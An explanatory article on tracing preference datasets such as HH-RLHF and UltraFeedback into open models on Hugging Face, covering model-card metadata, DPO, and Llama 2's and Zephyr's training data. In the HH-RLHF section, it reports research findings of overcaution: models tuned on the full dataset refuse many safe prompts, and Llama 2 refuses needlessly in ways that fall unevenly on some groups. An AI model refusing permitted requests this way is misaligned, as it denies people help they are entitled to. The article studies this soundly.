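# Tracing which preference datasets shaped which open models on Hugging Face

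## What a preference dataset is and what Hugging Face records about its use

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers, one marked as better. Developers use it late in training a chat model, to push the model towards the kind of answer that people, or another model, preferred. Gathering these judgments is slow and costs money, so many developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) use a dataset that someone else has published. A few of these datasets have been used to train a great many models, which therefore reflect the tastes of whoever wrote the prompts, set the guidelines and marked the answers.

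Much of this reuse happens on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. Tracing a preference dataset means working out which models used it, based on whatever Hub pages, papers and training code their developers made public.

People trace the use of preference datasets for several reasons. Dataset makers want credit, and OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, keeps a public list of the models tuned on its data, *Models Trained on Ultra Series*. Companies need to know whether the upstream licences allow what they are doing. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) gives compliance and security as the reasons why unknown links between models matter, and Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend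 to become more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes in violation of the parent's terms. Contamination is another reason, because if benchmark questions slip into a preference dataset, every model tuned on it may score better than it should. The Hub collection *preference datasets for dpo* includes a revised dataset whose makers removed prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other people want to know whose judgments a model carries, which requires looking at how the preferred answers were chosen.

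### How one answer wins

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "How long do boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" One answer is "About a week, if you leave them in the shell." The other also says about a week, then adds that peeled eggs dry out within a day or two and that eggs left out for more than two hours should be thrown away. Both are correct. A rater whose guidelines put completeness first will mark the longer answer as chosen and the shorter one as rejected, while the same rater would do the reverse under guidelines that penalise padding. Thousands of such pairs will teach a model to write long or short answers, but the pairs don't record which guidelines the rater followed.

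The rater can also be a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions work in which a model does the labelling and the only human guidance is a written rubric. Such a judge model often gives scores instead of picking a winner, and somebody then has to turn the scores into a pair. For example, a judge might give the short egg answer 3 out of 5 for helpfulness and 5 for brevity, and the long one 5 and 2. On a plain average, the short answer wins, 4 to 3.5. If helpfulness counts double, the long one wins, 4 to 3.67. Whoever writes the averaging step therefore also affects which answer is preferred.

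UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, argues that a binarized version, with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, forces a choice of values wherever helpfulness and safety conflict.

### Where the pairs enter training

A chat model usually goes through three training stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. The third stage is preference tuning, which has two common methods.

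The older way goes through a reward model, a separate model that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to raise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model produced by SFT.

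Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the model that best balances reward against the drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that one can compute from the chat model itself:

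$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over the pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The shift $s(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model in training makes an answer than the reference model does. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model in training closer to the reference model.

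Suppose the reference model gives the long egg answer (chosen) a log-probability of −60 and the short one (rejected) −20. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both shifts are zero and the loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. Some steps later, the model gives −59 and −29. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 9, a gap of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$. The pair now also has less effect on the weights, because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, each pair's effect scales with how wrongly the model still orders it. That scaling factor is now 0.27, down from 0.5 at the start.

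Now suppose the model had ended at −62 and −32 instead. The gap is again 10 and the loss is again 0.31, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than before. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the DPO program in its training library TRL, notes that DPO typically works by pushing rejected answers down more than by lifting chosen ones. The rejected answers in a dataset therefore matter as much as the chosen ones, and anyone tracing what a model learned has to find out who or what wrote both.

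The training method also affects how easily a dataset can be traced. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two methods. One uses the preference data to train a reward model, which then guides the chat model, while DPO trains the chat model directly on the data. When there is a reward model, the dataset may appear only in that model's documentation, so anyone tracing the chat model's data has to identify the reward model first.

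Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting new pairs. The answers in a reused dataset come from another model. When that model is unavailable, they suggest first training on the chosen answers alone and using the result as the reference model, so the same dataset is used for both imitation and preference tuning. The quick-start example in TRL's manual loads a binarized version of UltraFeedback in a single line, which makes that dataset very easy to choose.

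### What the Hub records

A trace usually starts at the model card, the README file in a model's repository. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the card has ordinary text and, above it, a block of machine-readable metadata. For an imaginary model tuned on egg questions, the two fields that matter most would look like this:

```
base_model: example-lab/kitchen-7b-sft
datasets:
- example-lab/egg-preferences
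```

The `datasets` field lists the Hub names of a model's training datasets. Once an author fills it in, the Hub links to those datasets under the heading "Datasets used to train:" on the model's page and lets visitors filter models by dataset. Each dataset's page also lists the models that name it in this field.

The `base_model` field names a model's parent or parents. The Hub uses it to build the model tree, which sorts derivative models into fine-tunes, adapters (small add-on weights that leave the parent's weights unchanged), quantized versions (compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits) and merges. The Hub infers the kind unless the author sets it in `base_model_relation`. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announced a switch that hides all derivatives and a filter that lists only one kind. Laufer and colleagues describe a tree for IBM's granite-3.1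 with 147 models over five generations; five of the base model's eighteen direct children are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies. Because a developer who fine-tunes a model may list only the newly added data, tracing all the datasets behind it requires walking up the tree and noting those listed at each step.

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends both fields, but *Repository Cards*, the reference for the company's Python library, lists them as optional and empty by default. According to *Building a model card*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course, one can publish a model without a card at all. Many authors leave the fields blank, and a fine-tune without a `base_model` entry does not appear in its parent's tree.

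A model's author usually fills in its card through a web form, by editing the file or with a script, though many training libraries also write metadata when they upload a model. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work by role. The developer who ran the training is needed for the optional section on training procedure. The template calls for one or two sentences on training data, and the project organizer may write them without ever having loaded the data.

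Even a complete `datasets` field is only a flat list of names. It doesn't record the stage at which each dataset was used, so pretraining text, SFT examples and preference pairs are listed together, and a dataset used for both SFT and DPO appears once. It also has no place for a dataset's version or subset, although the library's format for *evaluation* results has separate fields for the test dataset's configuration, split and revision. In a forum thread, *How can I tell what each dataset was used for?*, a user asked about a model whose card lists many datasets without separating training from evaluation. Someone replied that no established method exists and suggested looking for the paper or the training code, or asking the author, which is roughly what tracers do.

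Different publishers have released binarized copies of UltraFeedback under different names, so a search for one name misses models listed under the others. TRL's quick start loads `trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized`, but there are other copies, including `HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized` and `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences`. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* describes a dataset's card as a README with metadata, much like a model's. Optional metadata fields record whether a dataset is original or extends another, and how its labels were produced, with values such as "crowdsourced", "expert-generated" and "machine-generated". The metadata doesn't identify more specifically whose judgments the dataset contains.

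The lists also contain models whose uploaders never trained on the data. An automatic notice on the Hub, *Discussion tracking new models trained on HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized*, reports nine new models. Seven are compressed copies of TenyxChat-8x7B at different sizes, and an eighth is a compressed copy of TinyLlama's chat model. Only the ninth has a name that suggests its own DPO run. The nine models therefore represent at most three training runs on the dataset, probably because the people who made the copies carried over the original metadata.

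Software-generated model cards vary widely in what they record. *Model Card for dpo-fsdp*, which TRL generated in 2026, lists the versions of five software libraries and a full citation for DPO, but it describes the model as "a fine-tuned version of None" and lists no dataset. *Model Card for dpo-test-model*, by the Hugging Face employee evalstate, gives the parent model and a `dpo` tag but also has no `datasets` field. A third TRL card, *trainer output*, lists both a parent, which is a small SmolLM model, and a dataset, `HumanLLMs/Human-Like-DPO-Dataset`. Its sample code loads the model as a text classifier named "rewarder", so the model appears to be a reward model despite the "DPO" in the dataset's name. For merged models, the common tool mergekit writes a card with the parent models, the merge method and the settings, so readers have to check the parents' cards for any preference data.

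### Declared use, actual use and effect

Three claims about a dataset and a model are easy to confuse: that somebody declared in a public document that the dataset was used, that the developers trained the model on it, and that the training changed how the model behaves.

A filled-in `datasets` field shows only what was declared. It can list datasets that weren't used to train the model and omit ones that were. The compressed TenyxChat copies list the datasets used to train their parent, and an author may list a dataset used only for evaluation. The developer of dpo-fsdp declared no dataset, but DPO requires preference pairs, so there must have been one. Training code that loads a dataset by name is better evidence than a card. A log or saved configuration from the actual run is better still, because code shows only what would happen if someone ran it.

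A record that a model was trained on a dataset doesn't show that the dataset changed the model. The card for evalstate's test model already described it as fine-tuned when the latest upload was labelled "Training in progress, step 5", and five updates would probably change a model's answers very little. To show that a dataset had an effect, someone has to train a second model in the same way without it and compare the two. If the egg model turns out to write long answers, the cause may be the preference pairs, the SFT examples or the parent model, and the card will look the same in each case.

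## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models. It trained the reward models that scored Llama 2-Chat's answers on human preference data that included comparisons Anthropic had started publishing in 2022. Meta reported this in its paper but not in its description of Llama 2 on the Hugging Face Hub.

Anthropic's dataset is called HH-RLHF. "HH" stands for helpful and harmless, and "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model.

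### Who made the comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on two crowdwork sites, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers in the US. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of it, and Anthropic kept working with those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied dialogues, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. It didn't select workers by how well their choices matched anyone else's. When the researchers later labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

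Workers wrote messages to Anthropic's models, picked one of two answers each time, and then continued the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful one. The published pairs list the less harmful answer as "chosen". Anthropic didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" and let workers use their intuition.

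Each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse answer, so the conversations tend to get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and recommended that anyone training a harmless chat model collect conversations that continue from the better answer instead.

The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The second added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third added 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, collected with models that Anthropic was retraining about once a week. In total, there were about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

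Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen answers in the harmless part of the dataset. In 11.8% of them, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, by repeating the question, asking for more information or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were themselves harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on one reader's judgment. Still, the chosen answer is often just the less bad of the two. A reward model can learn from such a pair because it only has to rank the answers, but a chat model that imitates the chosen answers will copy the bad ones too.

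### What went into Meta's reward models

Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), has a table of the comparisons behind its reward models. The shares below are calculated from its rows.

| Source | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 1.5% |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 6.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 0.5% |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 35.6% |
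| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 2.6% |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.1% |
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 | 48.5% |

The seven open sources add up to 1,502,812 comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected itself. (All the rows together come to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the total Meta reported.) Anthropic's share is small, but its pairs average three turns per dialogue, compared with one for the other open sources and 3.9 for Meta's own data.

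Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Meta cited their work on this tension and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each on its own mixture of preference data.

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat's safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90% of the mixture. The other 10% were helpfulness comparisons from Meta and open datasets. Including them made the model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

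For the helpfulness reward model, Meta used all its own helpfulness comparisons and added "equal parts" of the remaining data, sampled from its safety comparisons and the open datasets. It isn't clear whether the additions were equal in number to the helpfulness data or only to each other, or how many of Anthropic's pairs were included. If Meta sampled at random from the pooled open comparisons, about 11% of the sample would come from Anthropic and 69% from StackExchange. If it sampled equally from each of the seven open datasets, Anthropic's two would supply 29%.

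Meta first used open data to start training its reward models while its own raters were still comparing responses. It kept the open data because it saw no harm from it, and because more varied comparisons might make the reward models harder to exploit.

The finished reward models were fairly good at predicting what Anthropic's workers would choose. The safety model matched their choices in 74.7% of the harmlessness test pairs, and the helpfulness model did so in 72.0% of the helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test, but that test includes near-ties, on which the model did little better than chance, while Anthropic had removed its weakest preferences. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the model had learned the preferences of Anthropic's raters better than those of Meta's.

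### From scores to the chat model

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with these scores. For the first several versions, it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest chat model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the best one. Meta later added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that directly raises the expected score. PPO normally used an answer's helpfulness score, but it used the safety score instead if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15.

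On an ordinary prompt, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety gets a combined score of 0.1. It loses to an answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, which gets a combined score of 0.7. The score from the safety model, which was trained on all of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, could therefore replace the helpfulness score on any prompt. Meta then rescaled the combined score and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

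The smaller chat models are one step further from the preference data. Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the selected answers. An Anthropic worker's preference could influence the 7-billion-parameter chat model through a reward model and then through the larger model's answers.

Anthropic's data may also have indirectly influenced the 1.4 million comparisons that the table lists as Meta's own. Meta's raters compared answers from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat, so if reward models built on open data shaped the early versions, they also shaped the answers the raters saw. The paper does not measure this effect.

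### What the model card leaves out

On the Hub, the model card for the 7-billion-parameter base model describes the whole Llama 2 family. Its only sentence on fine-tuning data mentions "publicly available instruction datasets" and over one million new human-annotated examples. The card does not name HH-RLHF or any other preference dataset.

The paper makes it possible to work out what the card's sentence covers. The instruction datasets are the public instruction data with which Meta began SFT. The million new examples must be mostly Meta's own 1.4 million comparisons, since it collected only 27,540 SFT examples. The sentence doesn't mention the 1.5 million open comparisons. It isn't false, because it only lists what the data "includes", but someone who read only the card would think nearly all the preference data was new. The card for the chat version, Meta's *Llama 2 7b chat hf*, begins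 with the same family description.

A metadata search would find Llama 2-Chat only if Meta had entered `Anthropic/hh-rlhf` in the `datasets` field, and the card's text gives no reason to think it did. Chehbouni and colleagues linked to the Hub's filter for that field when they wrote that HH-RLHF had been used to train more than 200 models. The filter misses any model whose developers declared the dataset only in a paper. It can also include compressed copies that nobody trained on the pairs, as the UltraFeedback notice did.

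Meta's Llama 2 paper has a table that names the open preference datasets used for Llama 2-Chat and gives the number of comparisons in each, so the link between the datasets and the model is easy to establish. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, overlooks this table in its Llama 2-Chat entry, where its compilers report finding no detail on datasets in the paper. That is fair for the pretraining text, which Meta describes only as a new mix of public online data.

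### Why DPO on the same pairs is easier to see

Suppose an Anthropic worker had preferred the long answer about boiled eggs, and a developer runs DPO on that pair and others like it. Anyone with both the tuned model and its reference model can then compute the shifts $s(y)$ on the published pairs and check whether they are larger for the chosen answers than for the rejected ones. If they are, that is only weak evidence that the developer trained on these pairs, because similar data from elsewhere could have the same effect.

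During preference tuning in Meta's pipeline, the egg pair slightly changes a reward model trained on a great many other pairs as well. The reward model then scores Llama 2-Chat's own answers, perhaps about rice or tax returns, and the chat model learns from those scores rather than from either egg answer. The pair can pass on at most a general preference, such as one for complete answers, which could also have come from StackExchange users or Meta's raters.

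Chehbouni and colleagues could test the direct route because they controlled every step of it. They took three older models with little safety training, fine-tuned them on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of HH-RLHF and another on the full dataset. GPT-2 Large refused 0.08% of unsafe prompts when trained on the helpful part and 61% when trained on the full dataset, but its refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 0.1% to 34%. Pythia and OPT showed the same pattern.

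Some of the answers counted as refusals weren't refusals. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they noticed more answers in which the model apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the fully trained GPT-2's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. These apologies probably come from the large share of chosen answers in which Anthropic's model had failed.

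Chehbouni and colleagues point to a related problem in Llama 2. Their earlier case study of its safeguards found needless refusals that affected some demographic groups more than others. Anthropic's harmlessness pairs may well have contributed, but Meta's own safety comparisons or its safety examples for SFT could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the safety reward model without Anthropic's pairs and then tune the chat model again. Outsiders lack the materials to do this. When the newsletter Interconnects reviewed the release in *Llama 2*, it found no sign that Meta would publish either the reward models or the preference data.

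### Later reuse

Developers still train on HH-RLHF. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) first fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on 10,000 examples from the helpful part of the dataset and then ran DPO on 12,000. Only the first of their three rounds used Anthropic's answers. After each round, the current model wrote new answers to the training prompts, and a reward model, UltraRM-13B, ranked them to make the next round's pairs. The final model therefore depends less on the work of Anthropic's workers than the dataset's name in the paper suggests. In most of their experiments, Fu and Xue also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs to test how their method coped with bad labels.

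HH-RLHF also appears in larger mixtures. RLHFlow, an open project for preference tuning, combined eight preference datasets into one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports that 115,396 of the mixture's 796,391 pairs, about 14%, come from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The largest source is UltraFeedback, with 340,025. The harmless part of HH-RLHF is absent, so a model trained on the mixture learns from different data than Meta's safety reward model did, though both could be described as trained on HH-RLHF. The number of helpfulness pairs also differs from Meta's 122,387 and Anthropic's roughly 118,000, probably because each group split or cleaned the data differently.

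Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on the RLHFlow mixture and used it to prepare data for DPO. A Gemma model generated the answers, the reward model selected the preferred ones, and a chat model was trained on the resulting pairs. The pairs may contain no text from HH-RLHF, but Anthropic's workers still influenced which answers were preferred, because their comparisons helped train the reward model. DPO data is easy to trace only as far as the pairs. If a reward model labelled them, the tracer also has to find out what that model was trained on.

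## UltraFeedback: one dataset, several versions and the models trained on them

UltraFeedback, the largest source in the RLHFlow mixture, takes all its ratings from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues describe how they built the dataset, which OpenBMB hosts on the Hub as `openbmb/UltraFeedback`. It contains four scored answers to each prompt but no ready-made pairs. Several groups have since used the scores to make pairs in different ways, and developers often call any of the resulting datasets "UltraFeedback".

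### Prompts, answers and scores

Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Another 10,000 came from UltraChat, which contains dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, which contains instructions that a language model made harder step by step. Most of the other 24,000 or so came from FLAN, a large collection of language exercises. The rest were all of TruthfulQA and the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises. Every conversation is a single prompt and answer. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include any about safety.

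The answers came from 17 chat models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard) and 14 were open, including Alpaca, Vicuna, Falcon and three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. Four models, picked at random, answered each prompt. The researchers included strong and weak models from the same family so that a family's writing style wouldn't always go with good or bad answers. Before each model answered, they also gave it a principle to follow. They wrote one principle by hand for each of the four qualities they wanted to score, then had GPT-4 write ten more using each one as an example.

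GPT-4 therefore wrote most of the principles, some of the answers and all of the scores. If each model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 answered about 24% of the prompts and then graded its own answers alongside those of three other models. The GPT models scored highest on all four qualities. They were probably the best models in the pool, but a grader that favoured its own style could have produced the same ranking, and Cui and colleagues warn that language models can prefer certain styles and lengths.

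By the same arithmetic, about 58% of the prompts have at least one answer from a Llama 2-Chat model. Anthropic's comparisons had helped shape those models, so its workers' preferences may have slightly influenced UltraFeedback through the answers.

GPT-4 scored the answers in two ways. In the first, it received a prompt with all four answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues supplied a written description of what each score means and asked for a reason with every rating. In the second, GPT-4 received each answer on its own, wrote a critique in the role of a tutor and gave a single overall score out of 10.

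The researchers checked GPT-4's judgments against those of three students, who compared 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4's verdict matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore stand in for one student about as well as another student could, but that is a modest standard, since any two students disagreed on more than 40% of pairs.

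### Two scores, two winners

Suppose four models answer the boiled-egg question and GPT-4 gives these invented scores:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About a week, in the shell." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| The same, with advice on peeled eggs and eggs left out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| "It depends on your fridge." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
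| "Two months." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

The short answer has the higher mean across the four ratings, 4.5 to 4.25, but the long one has the higher overall score, 8 to 7. Both results are reasonable, because helpfulness makes up only a quarter of the mean, while a tutor who gives one mark for everything may care more about completeness.

Whoever makes the pairs must also pick a rejected answer. If the short answer is preferred and the rejected one is drawn at random, the rejected answer may be the long one, the vague one or "Two months." The pair teaches a model to be brief if the rejected answer is the long one, but teaches it a fact about eggs if the rejected answer is "Two months."

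Each prompt in UltraFeedback has four answers, which make six possible pairs. Cui and colleagues took 340,025 pairs from the dataset for their reward model, UltraRM, so a version with one pair per prompt keeps less than a fifth of those comparisons.

Cui and colleagues also trained one version of UltraRM on the mean of the four ratings and another on the overall score, leaving the rest of the training data unchanged. Across four sets of human preferences, the version trained on the mean picked the answer people preferred 71.0% of the time on average, and the other 69.9%. Most of the gap came from OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggest that the mean did better because GPT-4 applied a steadier standard when it saw all four answers at once. The average difference of about one point is too small to settle which score is better.

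UltraRM was trained on 749,702 preference pairs, 45% of them from UltraFeedback and 16% from the helpful part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. UltraRM-13B ranked the answers in the later rounds of Fu and Xue's training, so the preferences of Anthropic's workers probably still slightly influenced those rounds.

### The versions and the scoring fault

Hugging Face's H4 team made the first widely used set of pairs, `HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized`, for the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta. According to *Zephyr*, the model's 2023 paper by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, the chosen answer is the one with the highest mean score, and the rejected answer is a random pick from the other three. The team picked at random instead of taking the worst answer because it wanted more variety and a harder task for DPO.

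Argilla, a company that makes software for labelling and checking data, gives a different account, in which Hugging Face used the overall score. In late 2023, Argilla's staff loaded the UltraFeedback pairs into the company's software, sorted them by the rating of the chosen answer and noticed that some of the top-rated answers were bad. When they compared the scores with GPT-4's written critiques, they found harsh critiques of answers whose score was usually 10, the maximum. They soon had hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases.

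In the egg table, the fault would be like an overall score of 10 for "Two months" next to a critique that calls it dangerous advice. That answer would beat the other three on the overall score, so models trained on the dataset would learn to prefer it. It would still come last on the mean of the four ratings.

Argilla reported the bug to the UltraFeedback project and told Hugging Face. While waiting for the original scores to be fixed, it made its own pairs from the mean of the four ratings and published them as `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences`. The chosen answer changed for about half the prompts. The bug can explain only a small part of that, because 2,000 bad examples affect at most about 3% of the prompts. Most of the changes must come from the new scoring rule and from how each group broke ties.

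This also suggests that Hugging Face chose its winners by the overall score rather than the mean, a point on which the two accounts conflict. If it had already used the mean, the two sets of winners would differ only through ties and processing, which seem unlikely to change half of them. According to the model card for *notus-7b-v1*, which Argilla trained on the new pairs, Hugging Face also ran an extra experiment to check the new method, which it probably wouldn't have needed to do if it had already been using that method. Anyone who has the original scores as they stood when Hugging Face made its pairs could check by working out the winners again.

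Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, pointed out that UltraFeedback contained test questions from TruthfulQA. Ai2 and Argilla then each published a version without the TruthfulQA prompts.

| Name on the Hub | Made by | How the chosen answer was picked | TruthfulQA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openbmb/UltraFeedback` | Cui and colleagues | No pairs, only four scored answers per prompt | Included |
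| `HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized` | Hugging Face | Probably by overall score | Included |
| `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences` | Argilla | By mean of four ratings | Included |
| `allenai/ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned` | Ai2 | Probably as in Hugging Face's version | Removed |
| `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences-cleaned` | Argilla | By mean of four ratings | Removed |

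The entry for Ai2's winners is a guess based on the dataset's name. If it is right, the two cleaned versions have nearly the same prompts but different chosen answers for roughly half of them. The Hub collection *preference datasets for dpo* describes another version by Argilla that pairs the chosen answer with every rejected answer instead of a random one. It has up to three times as many pairs, so each chosen answer appears more often in training.

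### What Notus scored against Zephyr

Argilla used its new pairs to train Notus-7B, which it released on 1 December 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Notus*, a catalogue copy of the project's README. Notus-7B started from the same SFT model as Zephyr-7B-beta and followed the same recipe, so Argilla says the preference dataset was the only difference between the two models. This makes comparing them unusually close to a controlled test of two versions of a dataset.

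| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won, judged by GPT-4) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Average of seven tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 52.15 | 52.89 |

The TruthfulQA scores are unreliable for both models because both had trained on its prompts. Most of the other differences are small, and each model was trained only once, so chance could explain several of them. Changing half the winners had little effect on these scores, possibly because the two rules pick different winners mainly when both answers are good, as with the short and long egg answers. Such a change might alter the length or tone of a model's answers without much effect on GPT-4's ratings of their quality.

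An earlier draft of the card made the improvement look larger. It compared Argilla's own test results for Notus with Zephyr's leaderboard results, and showed Notus ahead on GSM8K by 39.5 to 12.74. In the leaderboard's own run, Notus scored 15.16. Either the test set-up differed or Argilla changed the model between the two runs. The draft also listed the training data under another name, `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-avg-rating-for-dpo`. The name suggests the same averaging rule, but the pairs may differ from those in the final release.

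### Following the versions into models

Notus is easy to trace because the metadata on its final card lists Argilla's version and the text explains where that version came from. Zephyr is harder to trace because the metadata for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* lists the binarized version, while the text describes DPO on `openbmb/UltraFeedback`, which has no pairs to train on. A reader who copied the name from the text would record the wrong dataset.

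The card's training log is consistent with the binarized version. Hugging Face trained on batches of 32 pairs and finished the first pass through the data after about 1,940 batches, so one pass covered about 62,000 pairs, or roughly one per prompt. A pass through all 340,025 pairs that Cui and colleagues made would have taken more than five times as many batches. The log doesn't show which score determined the preferred response in each pair.

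During Zephyr's DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers in held-out test pairs fell by about 45, while that of the rejected answers fell by about 83. This is the usual pattern in DPO, and it means that the rejected answers, which Hugging Face drew at random, also affected what Zephyr learned.

Ai2 copied Zephyr's DPO settings for Tülu 2, a family of chat models built on Llama 2. Nathan Lambert, an Ai2 researcher who had also co-written the Zephyr paper, reports in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, succeeded on the first attempt. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose five points in the first pass through the data, four in the second, and barely at all in the third. Lambert suspected that something about UltraFeedback itself made DPO work well.

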